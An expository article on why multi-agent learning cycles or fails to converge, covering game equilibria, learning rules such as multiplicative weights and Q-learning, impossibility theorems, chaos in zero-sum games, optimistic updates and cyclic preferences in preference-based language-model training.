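# What in the environment and the rewards makes multi-agent learning cycle or fail

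## How agents learn together and what can go wrong

Multi-agent learning is the study of systems in which several agents adjust their behaviour from experience at the same time in a shared environment. The agents may be trading programs, warehouse robots, bidders in an auction or characters in a simulation. It differs from ordinary machine learning in that each agent's rewards depend on what the others do, and the others are also changing. For example, a driver who learns that a side street is fast may find it full the next morning because other drivers have learned the same thing.

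A common shortcut is to use *independent learners*, agents that each run an algorithm designed for a single learner and treat the others as part of the environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work linking game theory and reinforcement learning, explains that this shortcut is exact while the other agents keep their behaviour fixed but fails once they learn. A single learner's updates are meant to raise its own expected reward. With several learners, there is in general no common quantity that all their updates raise. An update that raises one agent's expected reward can lower another's, so the group's behaviour can cycle.

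### Games and equilibria

A *game* is a situation in which each agent's reward depends on the actions of all the agents. Game theorists call the agents players and the rewards payoffs. *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) uses a game in which two players each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices differ. The players could be two robots choosing between two doors, each wide enough for one robot. Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

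| | Player 2: door 0 | Player 2: door 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: door 0** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1: door 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A *profile* is one choice for each player, such as "player 1 takes door 0, player 2 takes door 1". A *pure strategy* is to take one action for certain, and a *mixed strategy* is to pick an action at random, with a set probability for each. Suppose player 2 takes door 1 with probability $q$. Player 1 then gets an average reward of $q$ from door 0 and $1-q$ from door 1. Player 1's *best reply*, the action with the highest average reward given what the other player does, is door 1 when $q$ is below ½ and door 0 when $q$ is above ½. At exactly ½, both doors give the same average reward, so any mixture of the two is a best reply.

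A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In symbols, with $x_i$ for player $i$'s strategy and $x_{-i}$ for everyone else's,

$$u_i(x_i, x_{-i}) \ge u_i(x_i', x_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } x_i'.$$

A profile is an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium if no player can gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by switching. The door game has three exact equilibria. In two, the robots take different doors and earn 1 each. In the third, both flip a fair coin, collide half the time and earn ½ each on average. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can choose their actions at random. His theorem does not show how players would find one.

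Two classes of game come up repeatedly. In a *zero-sum game*, the payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one player wins, the others lose. If player 2 in the door game lost 1 whenever the choices differed, the game would be a version of matching pennies, the standard zero-sum example. In a *potential game*, one common function rises whenever any player improves its own payoff by changing only its own strategy. The door game is a potential game because the players' shared payoff is such a function. Garrido-Merchán notes that potential games are the class in which the learners have a common function to increase, and the convergence guarantees follow from that.

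### Five learning rules

Results about learning in games hold for particular learning rules, which differ in how much an agent has to know. Here $x_i(a)$ is the probability that player $i$ plays action $a$, $u_i(a, x_{-i})$ is the average payoff of $a$ against the other players' current strategies, and $\bar u_i$ is the average payoff of player $i$'s mixed strategy.

*Multiplicative weights update* (MWU) multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with its payoff, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

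$$x_i^{t+1}(a) = \frac{x_i^t(a)\, e^{\eta u_i(a, x_{-i}^t)}}{\sum_b x_i^t(b)\, e^{\eta u_i(b, x_{-i}^t)}}.$$

The *learning rate* $\eta$ controls how far one round of experience moves the strategy. An agent running MWU in this form must know what each of its actions would have earned, including the ones it did not take.

When $\eta$ is tiny, the ratio of new to old probability is close to $1 + \eta\,(u_i(a, x_{-i}) - \bar u_i)$. Shrinking the steps to nothing gives the *replicator dynamic*, the continuous-time form of MWU:

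$$\dot x_i(a) = x_i(a)\,\big(u_i(a, x_{-i}) - \bar u_i\big).$$

An action's share grows at the rate by which its payoff exceeds the player's average, and the agent needs the same information as under MWU. In the door game, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 take door 1. The equations become

$$\dot p = p(1-p)(1-2q), \qquad \dot q = q(1-q)(1-2p).$$

If $p$ starts even slightly above $q$, the gap widens until player 1 always takes door 1 and player 2 always takes door 0. If $p$ and $q$ start equal, they converge to the coin-flip equilibrium and stay there, and the players get half the payoff. So even in a potential game, the starting point can determine which equilibrium the learners reach.

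*Fictitious play* is older; it dates from the early 1950s. Each player tracks how often the others have chosen each action and best-replies to those past frequencies. With $\bar x_j^t$ for the frequencies of player $j$'s actions up to round $t$ and $e(a)$ for the pure strategy "play $a$",

$$a_i^{t+1} \in \arg\max_a\, u_i(a, \bar x_{-i}^t), \qquad \bar x_i^{t+1} = \bar x_i^t + \tfrac{1}{t+1}\big(e(a_i^{t+1}) - \bar x_i^t\big).$$

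The player must see the others' actions and know its own payoff table. Garrido-Merchán restates the classical results that the frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games and in potential games, but are not guaranteed to do so in every game. In one of his examples, both players earn 3 if both choose the first action, 1 if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. A player prefers the first action when it believes the other will choose that action with probability above ¼. If both start with a belief of 0.49, they choose the first action from the first round on, and its recorded frequency after 20,000 rounds is 0.99997.

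*Q-learning* needs much less information. The agent keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, a quantity that Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes as the expected return after first taking that action. After each step the agent corrects the estimate for the action it took:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\big).$$

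Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the situation, or *state*, that follows, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another, which is called *exploration*. It observes only the state, its own action and its own reward. States matter when actions affect both the current rewards and the next state, and such a game is called a *Markov game*. In a game with one state and no future, the correction simplifies to $\alpha(r - Q(a))$.

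*Policy gradient* methods skip the table of values and adjust the strategy itself. A policy is a rule that gives action probabilities in each state. If the numbers $\theta_i$ fix player $i$'s policy and $J_i$ is its expected total reward, the update is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n).$$

The agent usually cannot compute this slope, because $J_i$ depends on everyone's policy. It estimates the slope from play, making an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. In the version D'Andrea and Light analyse, each player sees only the states, its own actions and its own payoffs.

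None of these five rules uses the other players' payoffs, and this matters more than the differences between their formulas.

### Where learning can end up

Once the learning rule and the game are fixed, the players' joint strategy follows a path, which mathematicians classify by its long-run behavior. A *fixed point* is a joint strategy that the rule leaves unchanged. A *limit cycle* is a closed loop that nearby paths approach, so play settles into a repeating pattern. *Recurrence* means that the path keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point without settling there. *Chaos* is deterministic motion in which tiny initial differences grow until the path can't be predicted.

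In continuous time, the size of the game limits how learning can behave. When two numbers describe the whole system, as with two players and two actions each, paths lie in a plane and cannot cross. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) recalls the classical Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, which says that such a system approaches a fixed point, a cycle, or a slightly more elaborate figure that combines the two. With three or more dimensions, chaos becomes possible. The two-dimensional limit does not apply to rules that update in discrete steps, such as MWU, because a step can jump over an earlier part of the path.

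Whether learning converges can also depend on whether one looks at *day-to-day play*, the strategies in use at each moment, or at the *time average* over the whole history. Milionis and colleagues cite proofs that the average can behave well while day-to-day play diverges, cycles, recurs or is chaotic. Behaving well here usually means having *no regret*, which means that in the long run an agent earns on average at least as much as its best single action would have earned against the same opponents. When all players have no regret, the record of their joint play approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*, which are probability distributions over profiles from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. This set is generally larger than the set of Nash equilibria. In the door game, it allows a whole region of action frequencies, while Nash equilibrium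 allows only three points.

D'Andrea and Light prove a counterpart for Markov games. They study a policy-gradient method and an actor–critic method (one component estimates values while another adjusts the policy). They show that in the long run no player could have gained on average by swapping its current action in some state for one fixed alternative, even if the policies never converge. This result does not guarantee anything about the policy at a particular point in training, including the final version that someone might deploy.

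"Undesirable" can therefore mean several things, and a system may fail in one sense while doing well in another.

When agents learn together, their play may never settle. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that cycles need not be harmful in themselves. They cause trouble when the system's designers assumed it would reach equilibrium, as with an auction whose rules reward honest bids only if the bidders learn to make them.

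Agents may also *settle on an outcome that is bad for them*. The two robots that flip coins, for example, are at a Nash equilibrium, but each earns half of what it could. Hammond and colleagues call a failure to cooperate *miscoordination* when the agents share a goal and *conflict* when their goals differ.

A third possibility is that play settles on an outcome that is good for the learners and bad for outsiders. Hammond and colleagues call this *collusion*, and their main example is markets. A test that measures only the learners' rewards will miss it, because the learners are doing well.

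Last, play may be *impossible to predict*. Chaos is the extreme case. Phase transitions can also make play unpredictable, because a small change in a setting, such as how much the agents explore, can change the number and stability of a game's equilibria and abruptly shift the behaviour of the whole system. Play that never settles can still be predictable, as in a limit cycle, which an observer can forecast well.

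### Why a better rule is not enough

Two theorems show that the search for one learning rule that settles everywhere faces limits that don't depend on any particular rule's formula. Researchers have proposed dozens of rules over seventy years, and an engineer whose system cycles will naturally suspect the one in use.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved the better known of the two. They call a rule *uncoupled* if a player's change of strategy may depend on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoff function, but not on the payoff functions of the others:

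$$\dot x_i = F_i(x;\, u_i).$$

The players need not best-reply, improve their payoffs or behave sensibly in any other way. Hart and Mas-Colell also favour convergence by considering only families of games in which each game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. They require $F$ to be smooth and the equilibrium to be stable in the usual sense. This means that all eigenvalues of the matrix of first derivatives of $F$ at the equilibrium have negative real parts, so small displacements die out. Under these conditions, there is a game $\Gamma_0$ such that no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game of a family that includes all the games close to $\Gamma_0$.

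The proof is short enough to follow in full for one example, a three-player game due to James Jordan. Each player has two actions. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 for choosing differently from player 2, player 2 for choosing differently from player 3, and player 3 for choosing differently from player 1. Otherwise, the player gets 0. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability 1/2.

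Suppose that in Jordan's game player 3 gets a payoff $a$ close to 1, instead of 1, when player 3 plays its first action and player 1 plays its second. In equilibrium player 3 must be indifferent between its actions, so player 1's probability $y$ of playing its first action must satisfy $a(1-y) = y$. The new equilibrium is $(y, ½, ½)$, and a suitable choice of $a$ gives any $y$ near ½. A rule that converges in the changed game must leave all strategies unchanged at this point. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule changes player 1's strategy in the same way in both. Player 1's strategy therefore also stays unchanged at $(y, ½, ½)$ in the original game, for every $y$ near ½.

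If player 1 drifts slightly from equilibrium while the others stay put, its update does not push it back, because the derivative of $F_1$ with respect to player 1's own strategy is zero at the equilibrium. The same is true for players 2 and 3, so the diagonal of the derivative matrix is all zeros. A matrix's eigenvalues have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so these eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts. The equilibrium therefore fails the stability test, which contradicts the assumption that the rule converges. This happens because player 1's equilibrium strategy depends on player 3's payoffs, which player 1's rule does not use.

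Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem shows that an uncoupled rule that works on the neighbours of Jordan's game must fail on Jordan's game itself. It does not show that one game defeats every uncoupled rule, since for any single game one could program the players to move to its known equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do converge for two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games. They suggest this is because knowing that a game belongs to such a family already tells a player something about the other's payoffs. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria, in which the players' choices may be statistically linked. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that if a game has a pure Nash equilibrium, players who experiment at random and recall the last two periods of play can reach such an equilibrium with probability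 one. But this is a search procedure, whereas the 2003 theorem directly covers the replicator dynamic and continuous-time fictitious play.

Learning can fail to converge even when every player can use everyone's payoffs. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the uncoupledness condition and proves that, for some game, no rule in a broad class converges. The class contains every continuous, deterministic map from the current profile to the next, in discrete or continuous time, that has every Nash equilibrium as a fixed point. Convergence here means that there is a continuous function $V$ on the set of profiles that falls strictly along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected group of equilibria.

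Their example is a two-player game with three actions each, which Kohlberg and Mertens published in 1986:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The equilibria of this game form a closed loop. Six pure profiles are equilibria, and changing one player's action at a time leads from each to the next: (1,1), (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2), (3,1) and back to (1,1), where the first number is the row. Every mixture along an edge of this hexagon is also an equilibrium. The set of all strategy profiles is a solid four-dimensional body without holes. If the height $V$ fell along every path down to the loop, the motion would carry this whole body into a thin tube around the loop. The tube has a hole, and continuous motion of this kind cannot create one. So no such $V$ exists,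 and under any rule that has the loop as an attractor, some starting points never reach it.

The theorem uses a demanding notion of convergence, which limits how much it settles. Milionis and colleagues illustrate this with a disc whose rim consists of fixed points and whose interior points all drift straight upwards. Every path ends on the rim. Yet no height function can decrease along all of these paths, because those starting just above the bottom of the rim would have to descend to the top, where the function has the same value as at the bottom. A learning rule for the Kohlberg–Mertens game can likewise bring every path to an equilibrium and still count as a failure under the theorem.

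The game is also *degenerate*. Its loop of equilibria exists only because several payoffs are exactly equal, and almost all games have no such ties. Milionis and colleagues construct a convergent rule for every nondegenerate game, which picks one equilibrium and moves straight toward it. They recover part of the impossibility result for ordinary games by considering approximate equilibria instead. For some $\epsilon$, up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a set of games with positive volume has no convergent rule. This result requires every approximate equilibrium to be a fixed point of the rule, which is a strong condition. The theorem does not cover random rules. Even jumping to random profiles eventually reaches an approximate equilibrium, though it takes exponentially long.

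Moving directly to an equilibrium is not a useful model of learning, because the agents would first need the equilibrium to be computed, and no efficient method for that is known. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that this computational difficulty is the real barrier. They conjecture that if some learning rule converges to equilibrium in every game and each step is quick to compute, then finding Nash equilibria is an easy problem (P = PPAD), which few specialists believe. They prove weaker versions, including one for rules that have an easily computed height function. The conjecture remains open, and they give a formal reason to think that the usual style of proof will not prove it.

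The theoretical results are less absolute than the paper titles suggest, but still firm enough for practical purposes. No known learning rule whose steps take little computation settles in every game. The same simple rules do settle in some classes of games, which are defined by the structure of their payoffs.

### Causes in the game and causes in the algorithm

Hammond and colleagues divide the possible causes of undesirable dynamics into properties of the environment and the agents' objectives, and properties of the learning algorithms, namely their structure and their *hyperparameters*, the settings a designer chooses, such as the learning rate and the amount of exploration. Q-learning illustrates why both groups are needed. Under modest conditions, it is certain to find the best policy when one agent learns alone, but it can cycle when agents with partly opposed interests use it together.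 Hammond and colleagues add that most of the evidence comes from small, abstract games and simple algorithms, and that researchers do not yet know how far chaos in idealised, deterministic versions of learning extends to the noisy algorithms used in practice.

The effects of the algorithm and the rewards are not fully separable, as the door game shows. If both robots run MWU from the same starting probability, as two copies of one program might, they approach the coin-flip equilibrium when the learning rate is below 4. Above 4, they overshoot. Both crowd towards door 1, find it blocked, and then crowd towards door 0. At a learning rate of 8, both end up alternating between probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02 for door 1. Each robot then earns about 0.04 a round, although always choosing the same door would have earned it ½ against the same opponent. The threshold of 4 depends on the rewards,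 because the learning rate and the payoffs appear in the MWU formula only as a product. Multiplying the rewards by ten lowers the threshold to 0.4, so a learning rate that was safe before may no longer be safe.

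## Opposed interests and learning that circles

The two robots in the door game share a goal and overshoot only when their learning rate is too high, but learners with opposed interests can circle at any learning rate. The standard example is *matching pennies*, in which two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 to player 2 if they differ.

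| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell, one player would gain by turning its coin over, so no pure profile is an equilibrium. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability ½.

### Matching pennies in continuous time

Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads. Player 1 earns $2y-1$ on average from heads and $1-2y$ from tails, a difference of $4y-2$. For player 2 the difference is $-(4x-2)$. The replicator dynamic is therefore

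$$\dot x = x(1-x)(4y-2), \qquad \dot y = -y(1-y)(4x-2).$$

Suppose play starts at $(0.6, 0.5)$. Player 2 wants the coins to differ, and player 1 plays heads more than half the time, so $y$ falls. Once $y$ is below ½, tails pays better for player 1, and $x$ falls too. When $x$ drops below ½, player 2 shifts back towards heads. Once $y$ rises above ½, player 1 does too, and the cycle repeats without end.

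The product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays constant throughout, as differentiating its logarithm shows. The part with $x$ changes at the rate $(1-2x)(4y-2) = -2(1-2x)(1-2y)$ and the part with $y$ changes at the rate $-(1-2y)(4x-2) = +2(1-2x)(1-2y)$, so the two rates always sum to zero.

The product is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 0.0625, and falls to zero as either probability approaches 0 or 1. The points that share a given value below the maximum form a closed loop around the equilibrium, and play follows that loop. If play starts at $(0.6, 0.5)$, the product is 0.06 and $x$ swings between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. If it starts at $(0.9, 0.5)$, $x$ swings between 0.1 and 0.9.

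A small disturbance moves play from one of these loops onto a neighbouring one, and nothing brings it back, so the loops are not limit cycles. The behaviour therefore depends on the learners following the continuous-time rule exactly, which no computer program does.

### Finite steps push play outwards

One MWU step from $(0.6, 0.5)$ at a learning rate of 0.5 changes only Player 2's strategy. Player 2 plays heads and tails equally often, so both of Player 1's actions earn 0 on average and $x$ stays at 0.6. Player 2 earns an average of −0.2 from heads and 0.2 from tails, so MWU multiplies its odds of heads by $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.819$, and $y$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.450. The product $x(1-x)y(1-y)$ falls from 0.0600 to 0.0594, so play has moved to a loop further out.

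Every step lands outside the current loop, whatever its size. The reason is easiest to see in *log-odds*, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ for player 1 and $\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$ for player 2. MWU adds the learning rate times the payoff difference to each player's log-odds, so in these coordinates each step is a straight line in the direction the continuous path is heading at that moment. That line is tangent to the current loop. Because the loops are convex in these coordinates, the line lies outside the loop except where it touches it, at the start of the step.

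A smaller learning rate slows the drift but does not stop it. Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies the distance (in log-odds) by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. At $\eta = 0.5$, the distance grows by 12% a step and doubles about every six steps. At $\eta = 0.01$, doubling takes about 14,000 steps, during which play circles the equilibrium roughly 22 times, so over a few laps the spiral would look like a closed loop.

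*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proved that MWU moves away from equilibrium in zero-sum games with an *interior* equilibrium, one that gives every action positive probability. It moves towards the boundary, where some actions have probability zero. This holds even when the players use different learning rates, and for some learning rates that shrink over time.

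Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently reached the same conclusion for constant learning rates of up to ¼, with payoffs between −1 and 1. His proof tracks the quantity that the replicator dynamic conserves. Under MWU, this quantity grows at each step by an amount that depends on how much the payoffs of a player's actions differ, and away from equilibrium some always differ. It therefore grows without limit, which can happen only if some action's probability becomes arbitrarily small. In two-player games with a unique, interior equilibrium and a small enough learning rate, Cheung shows that at least two probabilities fall towards zero and recover infinitely often. In a real program, such a fall can be permanent, because MWU never raises a probability that the computer has rounded to zero.

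The calculations above assume that each player learns how its actions do on average against the opponent's mixed strategy. The drift also occurs when agents learn from sampled actions instead. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that once such agents' strategies leave a region around an interior equilibrium, the expected time until they return is infinite.

### Why larger zero-sum games also circle

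Continuous learning paths in matching pennies form closed loops because the game has only two probabilities to track. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* that in every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, almost every path is recurrent, meaning that it keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point, though it may never form a closed loop.

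Their theorem covers a family of continuous-time rules known as *follow the regularized leader*. A player using such a rule keeps a running total of what each action would have earned, then plays the mixed strategy that maximises this total minus a penalty for concentrating on few actions. A penalty based on entropy gives the replicator dynamic, and one based on the sum of squared probabilities gives a continuous-time rule related to gradient ascent. The theorem still applies if the two players use different penalties.

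The proof rests on two facts. One is that a quantity is conserved, as in matching pennies. For the replicator dynamic with interior equilibrium $x^*$, it is

$$G = -\sum_i \sum_a x_i^*(a)\,\ln x_i(a).$$

In matching pennies, $G$ is minus half the logarithm of the product. Its rate of change is the sum of the players' current payoffs minus the sum of what their equilibrium strategies would earn against the same opponents. The first sum is zero because the game is zero-sum. At an interior equilibrium, each player's strategy leaves the opponent indifferent between all its actions, so player 1's equilibrium strategy earns the same amount $v$ whatever player 2 does, and player 2's earns $-v$ whatever player 1 does. The second sum is therefore also zero, and $G$ never changes. Since $G$ becomes infinite when any probability reaches zero, no path can approach the boundary.

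The other fact is that the motion preserves volume. Each player's coordinates are the differences between its actions' running totals, which under the replicator dynamic are log-odds. An action's payoff depends on what the opponent does, not on how often the player itself uses the action. How fast a player's coordinates change therefore doesn't depend on those coordinates, and the matrix of derivatives has zeros along its diagonal, as in Hart and Mas-Colell's argument about Jordan's game. The sum of that diagonal is the rate at which a small cloud of starting points expands, so the cloud may stretch and bend, but its volume stays the same.

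Recurrence follows from a counting argument due to Henri Poincaré. If we record where a small cloud of points is after one unit of time, after two, and so on, the snapshots all have the same volume and lie in a bounded region because $G$ is constant. Infinitely many clouds of equal volume cannot fit into a bounded region without overlapping, so two snapshots must overlap, say those at times 5 and 12. Running the motion backwards by 5 units shows that the cloud at time 7 overlaps the original one, so some points have returned to the region where the cloud began. Applying the argument to ever smaller clouds gives recurrence for all starting points except a set of zero volume.

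Both facts still hold after some changes to the game. Multiplying one player's payoffs by 3 and leaving the other's alone means the payoffs no longer add up to zero, but play still recurs, along paths of a different shape. The theorem also extends to networks in which each player plays a two-player zero-sum game against each of its neighbours, uses the same mixed strategy against all of them and adds up the winnings. Mertikopoulos and colleagues plot a three-player version of matching pennies, in which the paths orbit a line of equilibria.

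If a two-player zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, the learners first abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and then circle among the rest. If matching pennies had a third action, "forfeit", that loses 2 to the opponent unless both forfeit, the players would gradually stop using it and play would approach ordinary matching pennies. Play can converge only when a single, pure equilibrium is left. If the third action were instead "claim", which wins 2 against heads or tails and ties against itself, both players would learn to claim and stay there. Opposed interests therefore cause circling only when the equilibrium requires the players to randomise.

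Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that these rules nevertheless have very low regret. Each player's average regret after time $t$ is at most a constant divided by $t$, whatever the other players do.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Recurrent play may still be regular enough to forecast, but Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, showed that a small change in payoffs can make it too irregular to forecast. They studied the replicator dynamic in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win pays 1, a loss pays −1, and a tie pays $\epsilon$ to player 1 and $-\epsilon$ to player 2, so the game remains zero-sum. As an example, they suggest two broadcasters competing for a time slot, with an audience that prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both show the same kind of programme, the broadcaster with the better reputation gets the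 larger share of the audience.

The equilibrium is the same for every $\epsilon$ that Sato and colleagues consider, with both players choosing each action a third of the time, but the learning paths differ. At $\epsilon = 0$, their simulations show regular, nearly repeating motion from every starting point. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, some of this motion becomes irregular. They estimate the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which tiny differences grow, for five starting points. It is clearly positive, which indicates chaos, for three of the five at $\epsilon = 0.25$ and for four at $\epsilon = 0.5$. The largest exponent at $\epsilon = 0.25$ is about 0.049 per unit of time, so a tiny difference doubles about every 14 units.

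Regular and chaotic paths are finely interwoven, so one cannot predict which kind a given starting point will produce. When two players have three actions each, their strategies together have four dimensions, the minimum for chaos in a continuous system with this kind of conserved quantity.

Sato and colleagues also argue that chaos makes it more believable that learners fail to settle. If one player's strategy moved in a regular cycle, an opponent who could extrapolate even crudely would exploit it, and the player would have reason to change its learning rule. Chaotic motion is much harder to exploit. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at equilibrium or in chaos. Neither the conjecture nor the simulations show that real learners, whose steps are finite and noisy, behave this way.

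### What time averages rescue

In matching pennies, play cycles, but its average over a full loop equals the equilibrium. Player 1's log-odds change at the rate $4y-2$ and return to their starting value after each loop, so the average of $4y-2$ over the loop is zero and the average of $y$ is exactly ½. The same argument gives ½ for $x$. In rock-paper-scissors, Sato and colleagues note that every path, chaotic or not, earns the equilibrium payoff on average, although the payoff at any given moment deviates more from that average than it would at equilibrium.

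This may be enough for someone who wants to compute an equilibrium, since they can run two no-regret learners against each other and average their strategies over the run. With finite steps, the guarantee depends on the learning rate. If the length of the run is known in advance, the rate can be chosen so that the average strategy's distance from equilibrium, measured in payoffs, shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. With a constant learning rate, as Cheung points out, the standard proof only bounds the error in proportion to that rate, however long the run.

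Averaging does not protect the agent that is playing now. On the loop through $(0.9, 0.5)$, player 1 at times shows heads 90% of the time, and an opponent who noticed could win an average of 0.8 a round by always showing tails. Player 1 will later favour tails for just as long, but that does not help against this opponent. Averaging is also harder when the strategy is a neural network, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not in general average their behaviour. The safe way to play the average is to store every past version and pick one at random each time.

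### Optimistic updates and exploration

A small change to MWU makes day-to-day play converge. *Optimistic* MWU counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts those from the round before:

$$x_i^{t+1}(a) \propto x_i^t(a)\, e^{\eta\left(2u_i^t(a) - u_i^{t-1}(a)\right)},$$

where $u_i^t(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ against the others' strategies in round $t$. This amounts to guessing that the payoffs will change next round by as much as they just did. In matching pennies, the guess makes each player turn back a little earlier. From $(0.6, 0.5)$ with $\eta = 0.5$, three steps of plain MWU lower the product to 0.0578. Three steps of the optimistic version, the first of which is a plain step because there is no earlier payoff to subtract, leave it at 0.0599. Near the equilibrium at $\eta = 0.1$, plain MWU moves about 0.5% further away each step, and the optimistic version eventually moves about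 0.5% closer.

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that optimistic MWU converges in its *last iterate*, the strategy in use when training stops. They assumed a unique equilibrium and didn't establish how long convergence takes. According to Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, later work found that for a given game with a unique equilibrium, the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor each step. But the factor depends on the game, and for a broad class of rules that includes optimistic MWU, convergence can take arbitrarily long even in games with only two actions per player. The guarantee also assumes that both players use optimistic MWU.

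Exploration is another way to stop the circling. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, study a smooth, continuous-time version of Q-learning in which a number $T$ sets how much each agent explores. In matching pennies, player 1's equation becomes

$$\dot x = x(1-x)\Big(4y - 2 - T \ln\tfrac{x}{1-x}\Big),$$

and player 2's gains a similar term. The new term pulls each log-odds back towards zero, so play spirals inwards. Any positive $T$ is enough in zero-sum games and in networks of them. With finite steps the pull must also outweigh the outward drift. If a version of MWU shrinks the log-odds by the factor $1-\eta T$ each round at $\eta = 0.5$, play near the equilibrium of matching pennies converges only when $T$ exceeds about 0.27.

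Hussain and colleagues also prove that this form of Q-learning converges in every game if the players explore enough. An exploration rate $T$ above $\delta(N-1)$ is sufficient, where $N$ is the number of players and $\delta$ is the most that one player can change another's reward for a given action by switching actions.

The drawback is that play converges to the wrong point, a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which better actions are more likely but worse ones keep some probability. In plain matching pennies this happens to be the Nash equilibrium, because the game is symmetric. If player 1 instead wins 3 rather than 1 when both coins show heads, both players show heads a third of the time at the Nash equilibrium, and player 2 loses ⅓ a round on average. With $T = 1$, player 1 settles on heads about 47% of the time, and player 2 could lose only about 0.07 a round by always showing tails.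 Lowering $T$ reduces this error but weakens the pull that stops the circling.

*Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* shows that, outside zero-sum games, learning can produce limit cycles and chaos when agents explore because their memory of past payoffs decays.

### Preferences that run in a circle

The same game can arise in the training of language models. Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt, A, B and C, and the judges form three equal groups. One group ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, yet two thirds of the judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

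Developers commonly train on such comparisons by fitting a score to each answer with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the difference between two scores determines how often judges prefer one answer to the other. No scores can reproduce the circle, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. If judges compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so training on them doesn't favor any answer.

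*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the scores with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Two copies of the language model play a game in which each one's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The payoffs add to 1, so subtracting ½ from each makes the game zero-sum. The aim of training is the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, a model that always answers A loses to C two thirds of the time, and always answering B or always answering C fails in the same way. The equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time.

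Finding it by self-play runs into the familiar problem. Let $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ be the probabilities of the three answers. Against the model's own current policy, A beats the 50% mark by $(p_B - p_C)/6$, and similarly for the others, so the replicator dynamic is

$$\dot p_A = \tfrac16\, p_A(p_B - p_C), \quad \dot p_B = \tfrac16\, p_B(p_C - p_A), \quad \dot p_C = \tfrac16\, p_C(p_A - p_B).$$

In continuous time, the product $p_A p_B p_C$ is constant, and a model that favours A drifts towards C, then towards B, then back to A. Finite steps move the policy outwards, as in matching pennies. One MWU step at a learning rate of 3 takes the policy from $(0.50, 0.30, 0.20)$ to about $(0.523, 0.257, 0.220)$, and the product falls from 0.0300 to 0.0296.

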